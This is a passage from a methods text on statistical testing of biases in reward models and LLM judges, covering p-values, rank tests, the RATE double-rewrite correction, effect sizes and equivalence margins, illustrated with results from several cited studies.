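where z* is a threshold corrected for the number of pairs. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the ranks of A and B depend on which other models are in the comparison. In one of their examples, A beats B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 on another ten. Comparing only these two gives a p-value of 1. After the addition of three other algorithms, their average ranks are 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant. In an example with real classifiers on 54 datasets, the test found a difference between the same two classifiers in seven of the ten possible groups of four that contained both.

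This problem could easily arise in an audit if developers compare their reward model with a rival and include several slightly worse versions of their own. Those versions can fall between the two models and widen the gap in rank. Adding other models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between two algorithms 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time when three much better algorithms were present.

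Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting for the number of pairs. This advice works better when there are many datasets. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) still uses the mean-rank approach, comparing eight regression models on eight datasets. With eight datasets, neither recommended test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.0078, but a Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs of models requires 0.0018, so neither test could have found a significant difference between any two models, however consistent the results. Comparing all 28 pairs this way requires at least 11 datasets.

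### How preferences change with the prompts

To find out whether a bias differs between two datasets, a researcher has to test the gap between the two estimates. A common mistake is to conclude that the bias differs because it is significant in one dataset and not in the other. Suppose the mean differences are 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the first is significant in a two-sided test at 5%, but the gap between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.17, so there is no evidence that the biases differ.

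Wang and colleagues measured the Skywork reward model's preferences for seven formatting features on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and on 64 requests for how-to guides. The last column gives the difference between the two results, with a 95% interval calculated from the published intervals.

| Feature | Broad mixture | How-to guides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.02 | 2.30 | +2.28 ± 0.31 |
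| Bold type | 0.39 | 1.04 | +0.65 ± 0.19 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 | +0.74 ± 0.23 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 | +0.72 ± 0.26 |
| Exclamations | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.38 ± 0.21 |
| Affirmative openings | −0.48 | −0.86 | −0.38 ± 0.18 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 | −0.14 ± 0.20 |

Six of the seven intervals exclude zero, even when widened by a factor of 1.73 to allow for the pooled rewriters. So the type of prompt affects how strongly this reward model responds to most of these features. The direction of the preference is more stable, and lists are the only feature for which the broad mixture shows no clear preference.

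Lists could still affect scores on some kinds of prompt in a broad mixture where their mean effect is 0.02. If a tenth of the prompts had asked for how-to guides and the reward model had added 2.30 points for lists on those, an average penalty of about 0.23 on the others would have produced the same mean.

The preferences that a benchmark treats as correct can also vary with the type of prompt. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separately searched each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. They used a language model to propose features as short true-or-false programs. They then tested each feature's association with the preference labels on one part of the data, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and retested the significant ones on another part.

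The results differed greatly between subsets. In Focus, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties such as length and formatting, mostly of the rejected answers. Markdown headers were predictive in Factuality, as was an instructional opening in Mathematics. In Safety, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, and the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with this feature as without it. In Precise_IF, which covers precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

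Ravuru and Srivastava describe these findings as recovering known biases of reward models, but they tested the benchmark's labels, not a reward model. An apologetic refusal may predict the preferred answer in Safety because refusing is often correct there. Their own experiments on a different task show that a model may not rely on a feature that predicts the labels. They found ten features that predicted the labels in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the features out to see whether two trained classifiers relied on them. One classifier relied on nine of the ten and the other on six. The one feature that neither relied on had an odds ratio of 10.

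The labels still matter for testing reward models across datasets. A reward model that favours apologies could score well on Safety because of this bias, while one that penalises long answers could benefit on Focus. Ravuru and Srivastava note that Precise_IF may contain no surface patterns, or only patterns that their programs can't express. It may also have had too few examples to detect weaker patterns. Without a direct comparison of the same features across subsets, the zero result is not evidence that Precise_IF differs from the other five.

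## What a very small p-value shows

Published tests for bias sometimes give p-values far smaller than any threshold requires. For example, Wang and colleagues had rewriters add invented details to answers about made-up events. The reward model scored these answers higher (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶), and the judge rejected them (p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁴²). The second p-value is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 139 times in a row.

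The second figure means that if invented details had no effect on the judge's choices on average, and the test's other assumptions held, a win rate as low as the observed one would almost never occur. Luck in the choice of prompts is therefore not a credible explanation. But the figure doesn't give the probability that the judge is unbiased or measure how strongly the judge penalizes invented details.

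### The probability that there is no bias

The probability that there is no bias depends partly on how common real effects are. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 attributes at the 0.01 level, ten of them have real effects, and each test has 80% power. On average, eight attributes with real effects and about ten without will test as significant. More than half of the significant results are then false positives, although each has a p-value below 0.01.

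With a p-value of 10⁻⁴², luck is no longer a concern in any realistic search. The remaining explanations don't depend on luck, and a small p-value does nothing to exclude them. For example, there might be a one-in-a-million chance that a coding error swapped the labels of the two answers, which is still vastly greater than 10⁻⁴². Once a p-value is below about one in a million, a smaller one adds almost no information, because a mistake somewhere in the study is much more likely than such a coincidence.

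### More prompts, smaller p-values

For a fixed effect, t grows with the square root of the sample size. If the mean reward difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a one-sided t-test typically gives these results:

| Independent prompts | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.00004 |
| 1,600 | 8 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 6,400 | 16 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ |

The preference is equally strong in every row. When t is large, p is roughly proportional to e^(−t²/2), so the number of zeros after the decimal point in p grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts.

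A weaker preference can therefore have a smaller p-value. In *Justice in Judgment*, Marchala Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked language models to review machine-learning papers and changed only the author's name and university. They compared ratings for the same paper under highly ranked universities, such as MIT and ETH Zurich, and lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos. For one model, the highly ranked universities had a win rate of 90.5%, with a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. For another, the win rate was 66.0%, but the p-value was 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 26 times smaller.

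These figures fit the highly ranked universities winning 19 of 21 untied papers with the first model and 130 of 197 with the second. The Wilson intervals are 71% to 97% and 59% to 72%, so the first model's preference is probably more consistent when it gives different ratings. But if both models reviewed the same papers, the university affected the second model's ratings more often, and the highly ranked universities came out ahead by 63 papers with that model, compared with 17 with the first. Because consistency and frequency point to different models, neither p-value is enough to determine which one is more biased.

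The way a study records ratings can lower the p-value, just as adding papers can. A version of the study with 126 papers reports results for two kinds of rating. A "hard" rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes, and a "soft" rating is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the model's probability for each and rounded to two decimal places. With hard ratings for accepted papers, Ministral 8B favoured highly ranked universities in 4.0% of comparisons and lower-ranked ones in 1.1%. With soft ratings, the shares were 71.5% and 23.5%. Marchala Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a much stronger hidden bias. But when ties are excluded, highly ranked universities won 78% of comparisons with hard ratings and 75% with soft ratings. Soft ratings mainly turn ties into wins and losses, and a win can be a difference of 0.01 on a ten-point scale. The larger number of decided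 comparisons would give a much smaller p-value even though the win rate is slightly lower.

This version also shows how easily someone could calculate a misleadingly small p-value. Each paper has 32 reviews, 16 for each group of universities. Comparing every review in one group with every review in the other gives 256 comparisons per paper, or 16,128 across the 63 accepted papers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the highly ranked universities won 2.0% of these comparisons and lost 1.1%. A binomial test that treated the comparisons as independent would give a p-value well below one in a million. But they aren't independent, because each review appears in 16 comparisons and all of the comparisons come from the same 63 papers.

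### Where the two p-values come from

The p-values for invented details look odd given the published estimates. The mean reward difference is 2.52 ± 0.51 points, and the judge's win rate is 0.156 (interval 0.132 to 0.184). Each of the 240 prompts has three edited answers, one per rewriter. The judge's interval is about as wide as a Wilson interval for 720 independent verdicts, so it evidently pools the verdicts on all three rewriters' answers.

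If the reward interval is also an ordinary pooled interval, its standard error is 0.26 and t is about 9.7. With 720 rows, the p-value would then be about 3 × 10⁻²¹, much smaller than the published 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues treated this result like those for their 17 candidates, doubling the second-smallest of the three rewriters' p-values (the partial conjunction test) and then multiplying by 17. They don't say they did this for invented details, which they tested in a separate case study. But their comparison of the rewriters on the test set pools 4,320 cases, or 240 prompts for each of 18 attributes, which would fit the 17 candidates plus this one.

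The next table shows what would happen if all three rewriters had given the same average result, with equally variable data and no ties.

| Calculation | Reward model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on 720 supposedly independent rows | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁰² |
| t-test for one rewriter, 240 prompts | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Doubled, then multiplied by 17 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Published | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴² |

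For the reward model, this calculation is within a factor of two of the published figure. Testing each rewriter separately accounts for most of the gap, and the two corrections together raise the p-value only 34-fold. The judge's published p-value is smaller than the calculated one, but the rewriters may not have given equal results. A win rate of about 0.13 for the second-strongest rewriter would produce the published value.

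The published intervals and p-values therefore measure different things. The intervals describe an average over three rewriters and are not corrected for the number of attributes. The p-values are for an effect with at least two rewriters and apparently include that correction. A reader who tries to derive one from the other will think one of them is wrong.

### Whether the judge's aversion is stronger

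The judge's p-value is 36 orders of magnitude smaller than the reward model's, but this doesn't show that the judge penalizes invented details more strongly than the reward model rewards them.

The p-value depends on how consistent an effect is as well as how large it is. The reward interval implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 7 points, almost three times their mean. If the differences are normally distributed, the reward model would score the answer with invented details higher in about 64% of pairs. The judge chose the other answer in about 84% of pairs, so it is probably more consistent than the reward model.

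A consistent preference is not necessarily a strong one. A judge that finds invented details slightly worse in every pair and one that finds them intolerable would both give them a win rate of zero. Verdicts also vary less as the win rate approaches zero, which makes t larger still. The reward model's scores do have sizes, but only in its own units, and the two p-values can't be used to convert those units into a strength of disapproval.

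### Extreme tails depend on the test

Tests that agree at ordinary significance levels can give p-values that differ by orders of magnitude in the far tails. For a win rate of 0.156 in 240 untied pairs, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁵, while an exact binomial test gives about 10⁻²⁸, ten million times as large.

The two tests estimate the variability differently. The t-test uses the variance of the observed verdicts, which is 0.156 × 0.844, or about 0.13. The binomial test uses the variance of an indifferent judge's verdicts, which is 0.25. The two variances are almost equal when the win rate is near 0.5, but when it is far from 0.5, the t-test's smaller standard error puts the result much further out in the tail.

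For triple spaces, Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ for the judge. A judge that chose by coin toss would reject triple spaces in all 240 pairs with probability 2⁻²⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷³, so an exact binomial test on 240 prompts could not give a smaller p-value, even for a unanimous result. The published figure comes from the tail of a t distribution, which is a good approximation near the centre but barely reflects how verdicts behave this far out.

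The judge is still clearly biased against triple spaces. The win rate with triple spaces was about 0.02, and any reasonable test would reject the hypothesis that the judge is indifferent to them. But the p-value's exact exponent depends on the test's assumptions, and nobody could collect enough data to check those assumptions at a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁵.

The error can matter when someone uses the p-value in another calculation. In Fisher's method, a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ adds about 850 to the statistic. The 5% threshold for combining 20 datasets is only about 56, so this one unreliable tail probability would make the combined result significant regardless of the other 19 p-values.

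### When the software prints zero

Wang and colleagues also give p-values for the correlations between rewriters. The correlation between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast was 0.531, with a published p-value of 0.0e+00. The actual p-value can't be exactly zero, because uncorrelated data could in principle produce a sample correlation that large.

The cause is numerical underflow. The p-value should be about 10⁻³¹², but the usual 64-bit number format keeps full precision only down to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, and software may round smaller results to zero. The other two pairs of rewriters had correlations of 0.508 and p-values of about 10⁻²⁸¹, which the format can store at full precision. Working with the logarithm of the p-value avoids the problem.

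A p-value printed as zero also stays significant after every correction for multiple tests, since multiplying it by 17 or by 1,300 still gives zero. In this case the size of the correlation matters and the p-value is of little interest, because nobody would expect two rewriters adding the same attribute to the same answer to produce unrelated changes in score.

Permutation tests have the opposite limitation, because they can't give very small p-values. Zang and colleagues calculated the p-value for their sign-flip test as (c + 1)/(B + 1), where c is how many of the B random flips gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. This formula, from Phipson and Smyth (2010), in effect counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements and keeps the false-positive rate from exceeding the chosen level. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1), when c is 0.

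With 999 flips, the limit is exactly 0.001, so no result can fall below 0.001 and earn three stars. The limit becomes more restrictive when the researcher corrects for many tests. Treating all 1,300 RM-Bench tests as one family and applying a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a p-value of at most 0.05/1,300, or about 0.000038. That takes at least

B = 1,300/0.05 − 1 = 25,999

flips per test. With fewer, no test could be significant, however strong the effect.

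Even 25,999 flips are barely enough, because a single flip that matches the real result would make the test fail. If the exact p-value were 0.00001, this would happen about 23% of the time. With 259,999 flips, up to nine could match without changing the decision, and the test would almost never fail for this reason.

Effects that reach the limit all get the same p-value, so p-values cannot rank them. For example, perturbations with t statistics of 8 and 30 would both get 1/(B + 1). The researcher would have to compare the effects themselves.

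### Edits that change something else

The main alternative explanation for a very small p-value is that the rewriter changed more than the attribute being tested. A rewriter asked to add a quotation might also correct the grammar, and that correction might change the reward model's score. The test shows that the edited answers score differently, but not which edit caused the difference.

Even if the attribute has no effect, any systematic flaw in the edits will produce a significant result given enough prompts. Suppose unintended changes raise the score by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. With 240 prompts, t would typically be about 1.5, which is not significant. With 10,000 prompts, t would typically be about 10 and the p-value about 10⁻²³.

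In an example from *RATE*, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. If only the opening had changed, this pair would mean that starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points.

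*RATE* corrects for this by rewriting the answer a second time to restore the attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. In this example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again but still had no typing errors. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect was zero.

The derivation divides the score into two parts:

score = f(W, Z) + g(ξ).

Here W is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, Z stands for features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ stands for features that it may change by accident. Both parts may also depend on the prompt. For an answer that starts with the attribute, let ξ₀ be the accidental features of the original, ξ₁ those of the first rewrite and ξ₂ those of the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives

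f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁).

The last two terms are the error. If rewriting usually improves the text, g(ξ₁) will tend to be larger than g(ξ₀), and the attribute will look worse than it is. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + g(ξ₂) − g(ξ₁).

If the accidental features of both rewrites come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average. The same holds for answers that start without the attribute, where the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The researcher can use the resulting differences in an ordinary t-test or sign-flip test.

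The average effect of an attribute on the score can depend on whether the original answers had it. For example, removing flattery from flattering answers may change the score by more than adding it to plain ones. *RATE* therefore defines a separate effect for each group of answers, then averages the two effects, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

### How well rewriting twice works

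In the experiment with film reviews, the researchers varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative, and so did the simple comparison of reviews that did and didn't start with a vowel. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

A second experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should have little effect on whether a review sounds positive. The researchers selected sets of 9,374 film reviews in which length was increasingly related to positive sentiment. The simple comparison's estimate changed greatly from set to set. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the relationship became stronger.

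These experiments test the method where the answer is at least approximately known. For real reward models, the researchers could only compare the method's estimates with those from the simple comparison. The simple comparison gave much larger estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several biases, including length, in an earlier model called FsfairX. By the two-rewrite estimate, the new model improved on length less than it first appeared to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

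The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for corrected typing errors, but less so when adding an attribute also lengthens the answer and removing it shortens the answer. The difference in length then stays in the comparison, however many times the researcher rewrites the text. The second assumption is that the score is the sum of its two parts. If the reward model gives more weight to good grammar in formal answers, for example, the effect of formality in tidied text will differ from its effect in the original.

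*RATE* proves that, under these assumptions and with independently sampled examples and bounded scores, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The paper presents this proof only as evidence that the approach can work under some conditions. A second rewrite doubles the cost of editing and adds noise, although rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost the researchers only about $60.

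The second rewrite is a useful check even if a researcher doesn't trust the assumptions. It has the same attribute value as the original, so any systematic difference between their scores comes from the rewriting. In *RATE*, answers rewritten twice for sentiment had a visibly different score distribution from the originals.

### The checks on invented details

To save costs, Wang and colleagues rewrote each answer once instead of twice. Most original answers lacked the attribute, so they compared the original with a rewrite that had it. This design failed in the experiment with typing errors. It could fail here too, because the original answers came from six open models, some very small, while the rewriters were more capable models that might tidy the text.

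The rewriters had instructions to make minimal changes and to leave mistakes in the original uncorrected. For invented details, they also had to keep refusals as refusals and compliant answers as compliant. Without this rule, an apparent preference for invented details could have been a preference for answering the question.

They also ran four checks on the edits for their 17 candidates:

| Check | Result |
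|---|---|
| Is the attribute present after editing? | yes in 77% to 99.9% of answers, depending on the attribute |
| Do different rewriters have similar effects? | correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Did the edit change only the attribute? | 95% to 99% of edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10, depending on the rewriter |
| Can a language model guess the attribute from a pair? | 93% of guesses scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity |

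A failure on the first check usually makes an effect look smaller, and is unlikely to make a bias appear where there is none. One attribute, telling conspiracy theorists that vigilance is responsible, was already in 33% of the original answers and was in nearly all the edited ones. If adding it again made no difference, the measured effect would be about two thirds of the true one.

The third check is the most direct test for unintended changes, but GPT-5 mini did the scoring and was also one of the rewriters. It gave its own edits the highest share of 9s and 10s. A score of 9 also allows minor changes that the attribute doesn't require. Triple spaces changed the reward model's score by more than a point, so edits that a language model rates as minor may still have a sizable effect on the reward.

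The second check can expose differences between rewriters but not errors that they share. Wang and colleagues compared the distributions of reward differences for four attributes. For triple spaces, invented quotations and claims of objectivity, they found no significant differences between rewriters. For claims to learn continuously from conversations, all three comparisons gave p-values below 0.02. The average effect was still positive with all three rewriters, so the finding of bias is fairly secure, but the estimated size of the bias depends on which rewriter made the edits.

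The guessing check shows that the attribute is usually the most noticeable change. It doesn't rule out smaller ones.

For some attributes, a researcher can avoid the problem altogether by using a short program, which can insert triple spaces or add "Hope this helps!" without changing anything else. Inventing details about a fictional event requires a rewriter, and the best additional control would be a second rewrite that removes those details. An unintended effect would have to average about 2.5 points to explain the whole result for invented details. That seems unlikely given the checks, but the p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ provides no evidence against it.

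### Reporting extreme values

A report of a very small p-value should start with the estimated effect and its interval, and state how many independent prompts the estimate is based on. For invented details, there are 240 prompts with three edits each. If the reward differences for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect widens the interval from 2.52 ± 0.51 to about 2.52 ± 0.72. Separate results for each rewriter would also help, like those Wang and colleagues give for their 17 candidates.

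Researchers can report the p-value as a bound such as p < 10⁻⁶, which readers are unlikely to mistake for a measure of strength. If the software prints zero, they should write p < 10⁻³⁰⁰, because p = 0 is inaccurate. They should also name the test, say whether it was one-sided, and give any factor by which they multiplied the p-value. Reporting t and the sample size lets others recalculate the p-value or combine it with others. For a permutation test, they should give the number of permutations, B. If no permutation produced a statistic as extreme as the observed one, they should say so and report p = 1/(B + 1).

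## How large a bias is, and how large it must be to matter

Judging whether a bias is large enough to matter requires a measure of its size and a margin, the smallest bias that the investigator treats as mattering. A p-value provides neither. Researchers use several measures of size, and a bias that looks serious on one can look trivial on another.

### Five measures of size

In the opening section's example, 100 reward differences had a mean of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.5. The **mean reward difference** is the average gain in reward from adding the attribute, so it is useful for thinking about training. It doesn't measure how often the reward model prefers the attribute, and its units differ from model to model.

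**Paired Cohen's d** divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. The result has no units, but it depends on how consistent the differences are.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of d above 30 for one comparison, because each condition had only three runs and the runs barely varied. The value of d also depends on which standard deviation is the denominator. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 5 points, dividing by that gives 0.06 instead of 0.2.

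The **win rate** is the share of pairs in which the answer with the attribute wins. It does not account for the size of each preference, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 6.

An **odds ratio** compares the odds of an outcome with and without a feature. For counterfactual pairs without ties, it is wins divided by losses, because an indifferent model has odds of 1. Odds ratios are hard to interpret without the starting probability. Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 2.0 for length in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. A ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 1% only to about 2%. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how many answers have the feature.

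Measuring the **share of verdicts changed beyond chance** requires verdicts from before and after an edit. The measure counts changes in both directions, even if they cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges. One of them, MiniMax M2.7, changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, though some of those changes were random. Its overall preference for one position was only 2 percentage points from an even split.

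| Measure | Value in the example | What it loses | Can it compare a reward model with a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward difference | 0.3 points | how often the preference occurs | no |
| Paired Cohen's d | 0.2 | the size in points | only after a conversion |
| Win rate | 57.9%, if normal | the size of each preference | yes, on the same pairs |
| Odds ratio | 1.38, if normal | the starting probability | yes, on the same pairs |
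| Share of verdicts changed | needs an edit to a judged pair | direction, and shifts that reverse no verdict | yes, if the scores become choices |

If the reward differences follow a normal distribution, the win rate is Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.2, this gives 57.9%. This formula fails when the differences are skewed or mostly zero. In the earlier example of 95 small gains and five large losses, d is −0.08, so the formula gives a win rate of 47%, but the actual rate is 95%. If an attribute adds one point on 4% of prompts and nothing elsewhere, d is about 0.2, but the win rate is only 52% with ties counted as half. A researcher with access to the scores should therefore count the wins directly.

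The effect sizes of Zang and colleagues describe changes in a reward model's confidence in the better answer. If those changes are normally distributed, a d of 0.2 means that confidence fell in about 58% of pairs, which is different from the model preferring some attribute in 58% of them.

### Tests against a margin

Weak effects can pass a test against zero. Among the hypotheses that passed Pope and colleagues' tests, the weakest in each set of prompts had an AUC of roughly 0.58 to 0.62. The AUC is the probability that the ratings correctly order two random answers, one from each version of the model, and guessing would give 0.5.

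A **minimum-effect test** checks whether the bias is larger than the margin m. Its null hypothesis is that the bias is at most m, and a researcher can reject it if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above m.

An **equivalence test** checks whether the bias is smaller than the margin m in both directions. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the effect is above −m and whether it is below m, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side has its own 5% test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that only an equivalence test or a similar interval method can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

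For a margin of d = 0.20, four results could look like this:

| Estimate of d | Pairs | 95% interval | Against zero | Against the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | −0.15 to 0.25 | not significant | undecided |
| 0.12 | 1,600 | 0.07 to 0.17 | significant | negligible |
| 0.22 | 100 | 0.02 to 0.42 | significant | undecided |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.24 to 0.66 | significant | larger than the margin |

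Equivalence tests can also check whether an edit left an answer's quality unchanged, which matters for calling a judge's reaction to the edit undesirable. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators rated each of 250 edited pairs for each of two biases, on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. All eight average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and none differed significantly from it. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equality, so the study also ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.30, fixed in advance, and all eight passed.

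An average effect can be negligible even when individual effects are not. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) warns that responses in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average of zero. For example, the Skywork model's response to triple spaces changed direction from topic to topic.

### Reward Auditor's rule

Zang and colleagues also use a margin, m, and judge a reward model unsuitable if p is below α and the estimated effect is above m. This is weaker than a minimum-effect test, because the p-value is for a test against zero effect and the comparison with m ignores the estimate's uncertainty.

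With 100 pairs and a margin of 0.20, an estimate of d = 0.22 meets the rule, since t is 2.2 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.015. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.42, so the true effect could easily be below the margin. If the true effect were exactly 0.20, a researcher following the rule would reject the model about half the time, whether with 100 pairs or 10,000. If it were 0.15, the researcher would still reject the model about 31% of the time with 100 pairs.

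Of the 107 significant effects published for the Chat subset, 94 have estimates above 0.20, but only about 37 have an approximate 95% interval entirely above it.

The rule also mixes two units. Zang and colleagues define the margin as a tolerable fall in average confidence, which is a difference between probabilities, but the rule compares it with d. A fall of two percentage points gives a d of 0.4 if the changes have a standard deviation of five points, while a fall of ten points gives a d of only 0.2 if the standard deviation is 50 points.

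### Fifteen judges and a margin of 0.05

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) built a margin into their definition of bias. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Nine of their twelve tests come from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, and they added the other three.

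Each test begins with a question and two answers, one of them known to be better. The researchers then change an answer or the judge's prompt and look for a change of verdict. Because a judge may also change its verdict at random, they sent every original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is

E = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change on repetition).

Suppose an edit would change a judge's verdict with probability q, and chance independently changes it with probability r. There are only two possible verdicts, so if both happen, the verdict returns to where it started. The share of verdicts that change after the edit is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, and subtracting r leaves

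E = q(1 − 2r).

With q = 0.20 and r = 0.10, 26% of verdicts change after the edit and 10% change on repetition, so the excess, E, is 0.16, which is less than q. E therefore slightly understates the edit's effect when a judge is inconsistent. On average it doesn't overstate the effect, as long as chance changes verdicts as often on edited prompts as on repeated ones.

Before chance changes are subtracted, the median typed model changes a smaller share of its verdicts than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests. After the subtraction, it does better in only three, because typed models rarely change their verdicts at random and so have less subtracted. The twelfth test, fallacy oversight, needs a different formula because it breaks the better answer's reasoning, which should change the verdict. Its bias is the share of verdicts that stay the same beyond chance.

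Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval is above 0.05 (five verdicts in a hundred). The table shows how many models have a bias in each test.

| Test | What changes | Typed models at 0.02 (of 8) | At 0.05 | At 0.10 | 2026 LLM judges at 0.05 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | an answer takes on an emotional tone | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Position | the answers swap places | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
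| Authority, better answer | it gains an invented citation | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Authority, worse answer | it gains an invented citation | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Bandwagon | a claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Compassion fade | the worse answer carries a stronger model's name | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Verbosity, better answer | padding | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Fallacy oversight | the better answer's reasoning is broken | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
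| Diversity | a note about an assistant's identity | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distraction | an irrelevant note about an assistant | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral note | a note calling an assistant a software engineer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbosity, worse answer | padding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are 88 combinations of typed model and test, excluding fallacy oversight, to which the significance test doesn't apply. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 81 of them show a significant excess, but only 43 exceed the margin of 0.05. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that relying on significance alone would mean counting almost every test as a bias, since even a few changed verdicts are significant for a judge that otherwise gives the same verdicts when rerun.

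The number of biases depends heavily on the margin. The median 2026 LLM judge is biased in six tests at a margin of 0.02, four at 0.05 and three at 0.10. The median typed model is biased in 8.5 tests at 0.02 and four at 0.10. Some conclusions hold at all three margins. Every typed model is biased in the sentiment test, and the median typed model has more biases than the median 2026 LLM judge. The gap in average excess is modest, with 11.5 changed verdicts in a hundred for the typed model and 9.7 for the judge. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a lower average than either, at 8.7.

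Counting biases this way also favours noisy judges. Solar Decide has the fewest biases of the typed models, with three, but seven of its other tests are unclear because their intervals include 0.05, or 5 verdicts in a hundred. For the same reason, an excess of 12 verdicts in a hundred doesn't count as a bias for Qwen3.8-27B in one authority test (interval 4 to 19), while an excess of 8 does for the typed model Jev in the position test (interval 6 to 11).

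The excess doesn't show why a verdict changed. Notes about identity changed no more verdicts than the neutral note, so the small diversity effect seems to come from adding any note at all. In the sentiment test, an emotional tone in the better answer lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and they may also have been less clear. It also isn't obviously wrong to mark down an answer for an invented citation.

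The typed models' probabilities also show shifts that the excess does not measure. In the authority, position, bandwagon and sentiment tests, there were 19% to 24% of prompts on which the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. Those shifts would matter if a developer used the probabilities as rewards in training.

### How the measure can hide a bias

In the two verbosity tests of the 2026 LLM judges, padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts in a hundred beyond chance, while padding the better one changed between 10 and 19. These judges penalise padding, and a penalty on an answer that was already losing rarely changes the verdict. CALM's original test pads only the worse answer, so it would have missed this penalty.

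Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias without editing any answers. For 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity bias has become small, but caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and one definition of the bias.

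Other measurements of the same models gave different results. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.0011, yet it strongly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's test with deliberate padding. In natural pairs, a difference in length usually comes with a difference in content. A judge could reward useful detail and penalise padding, and the two tendencies would partly cancel in the correlation.

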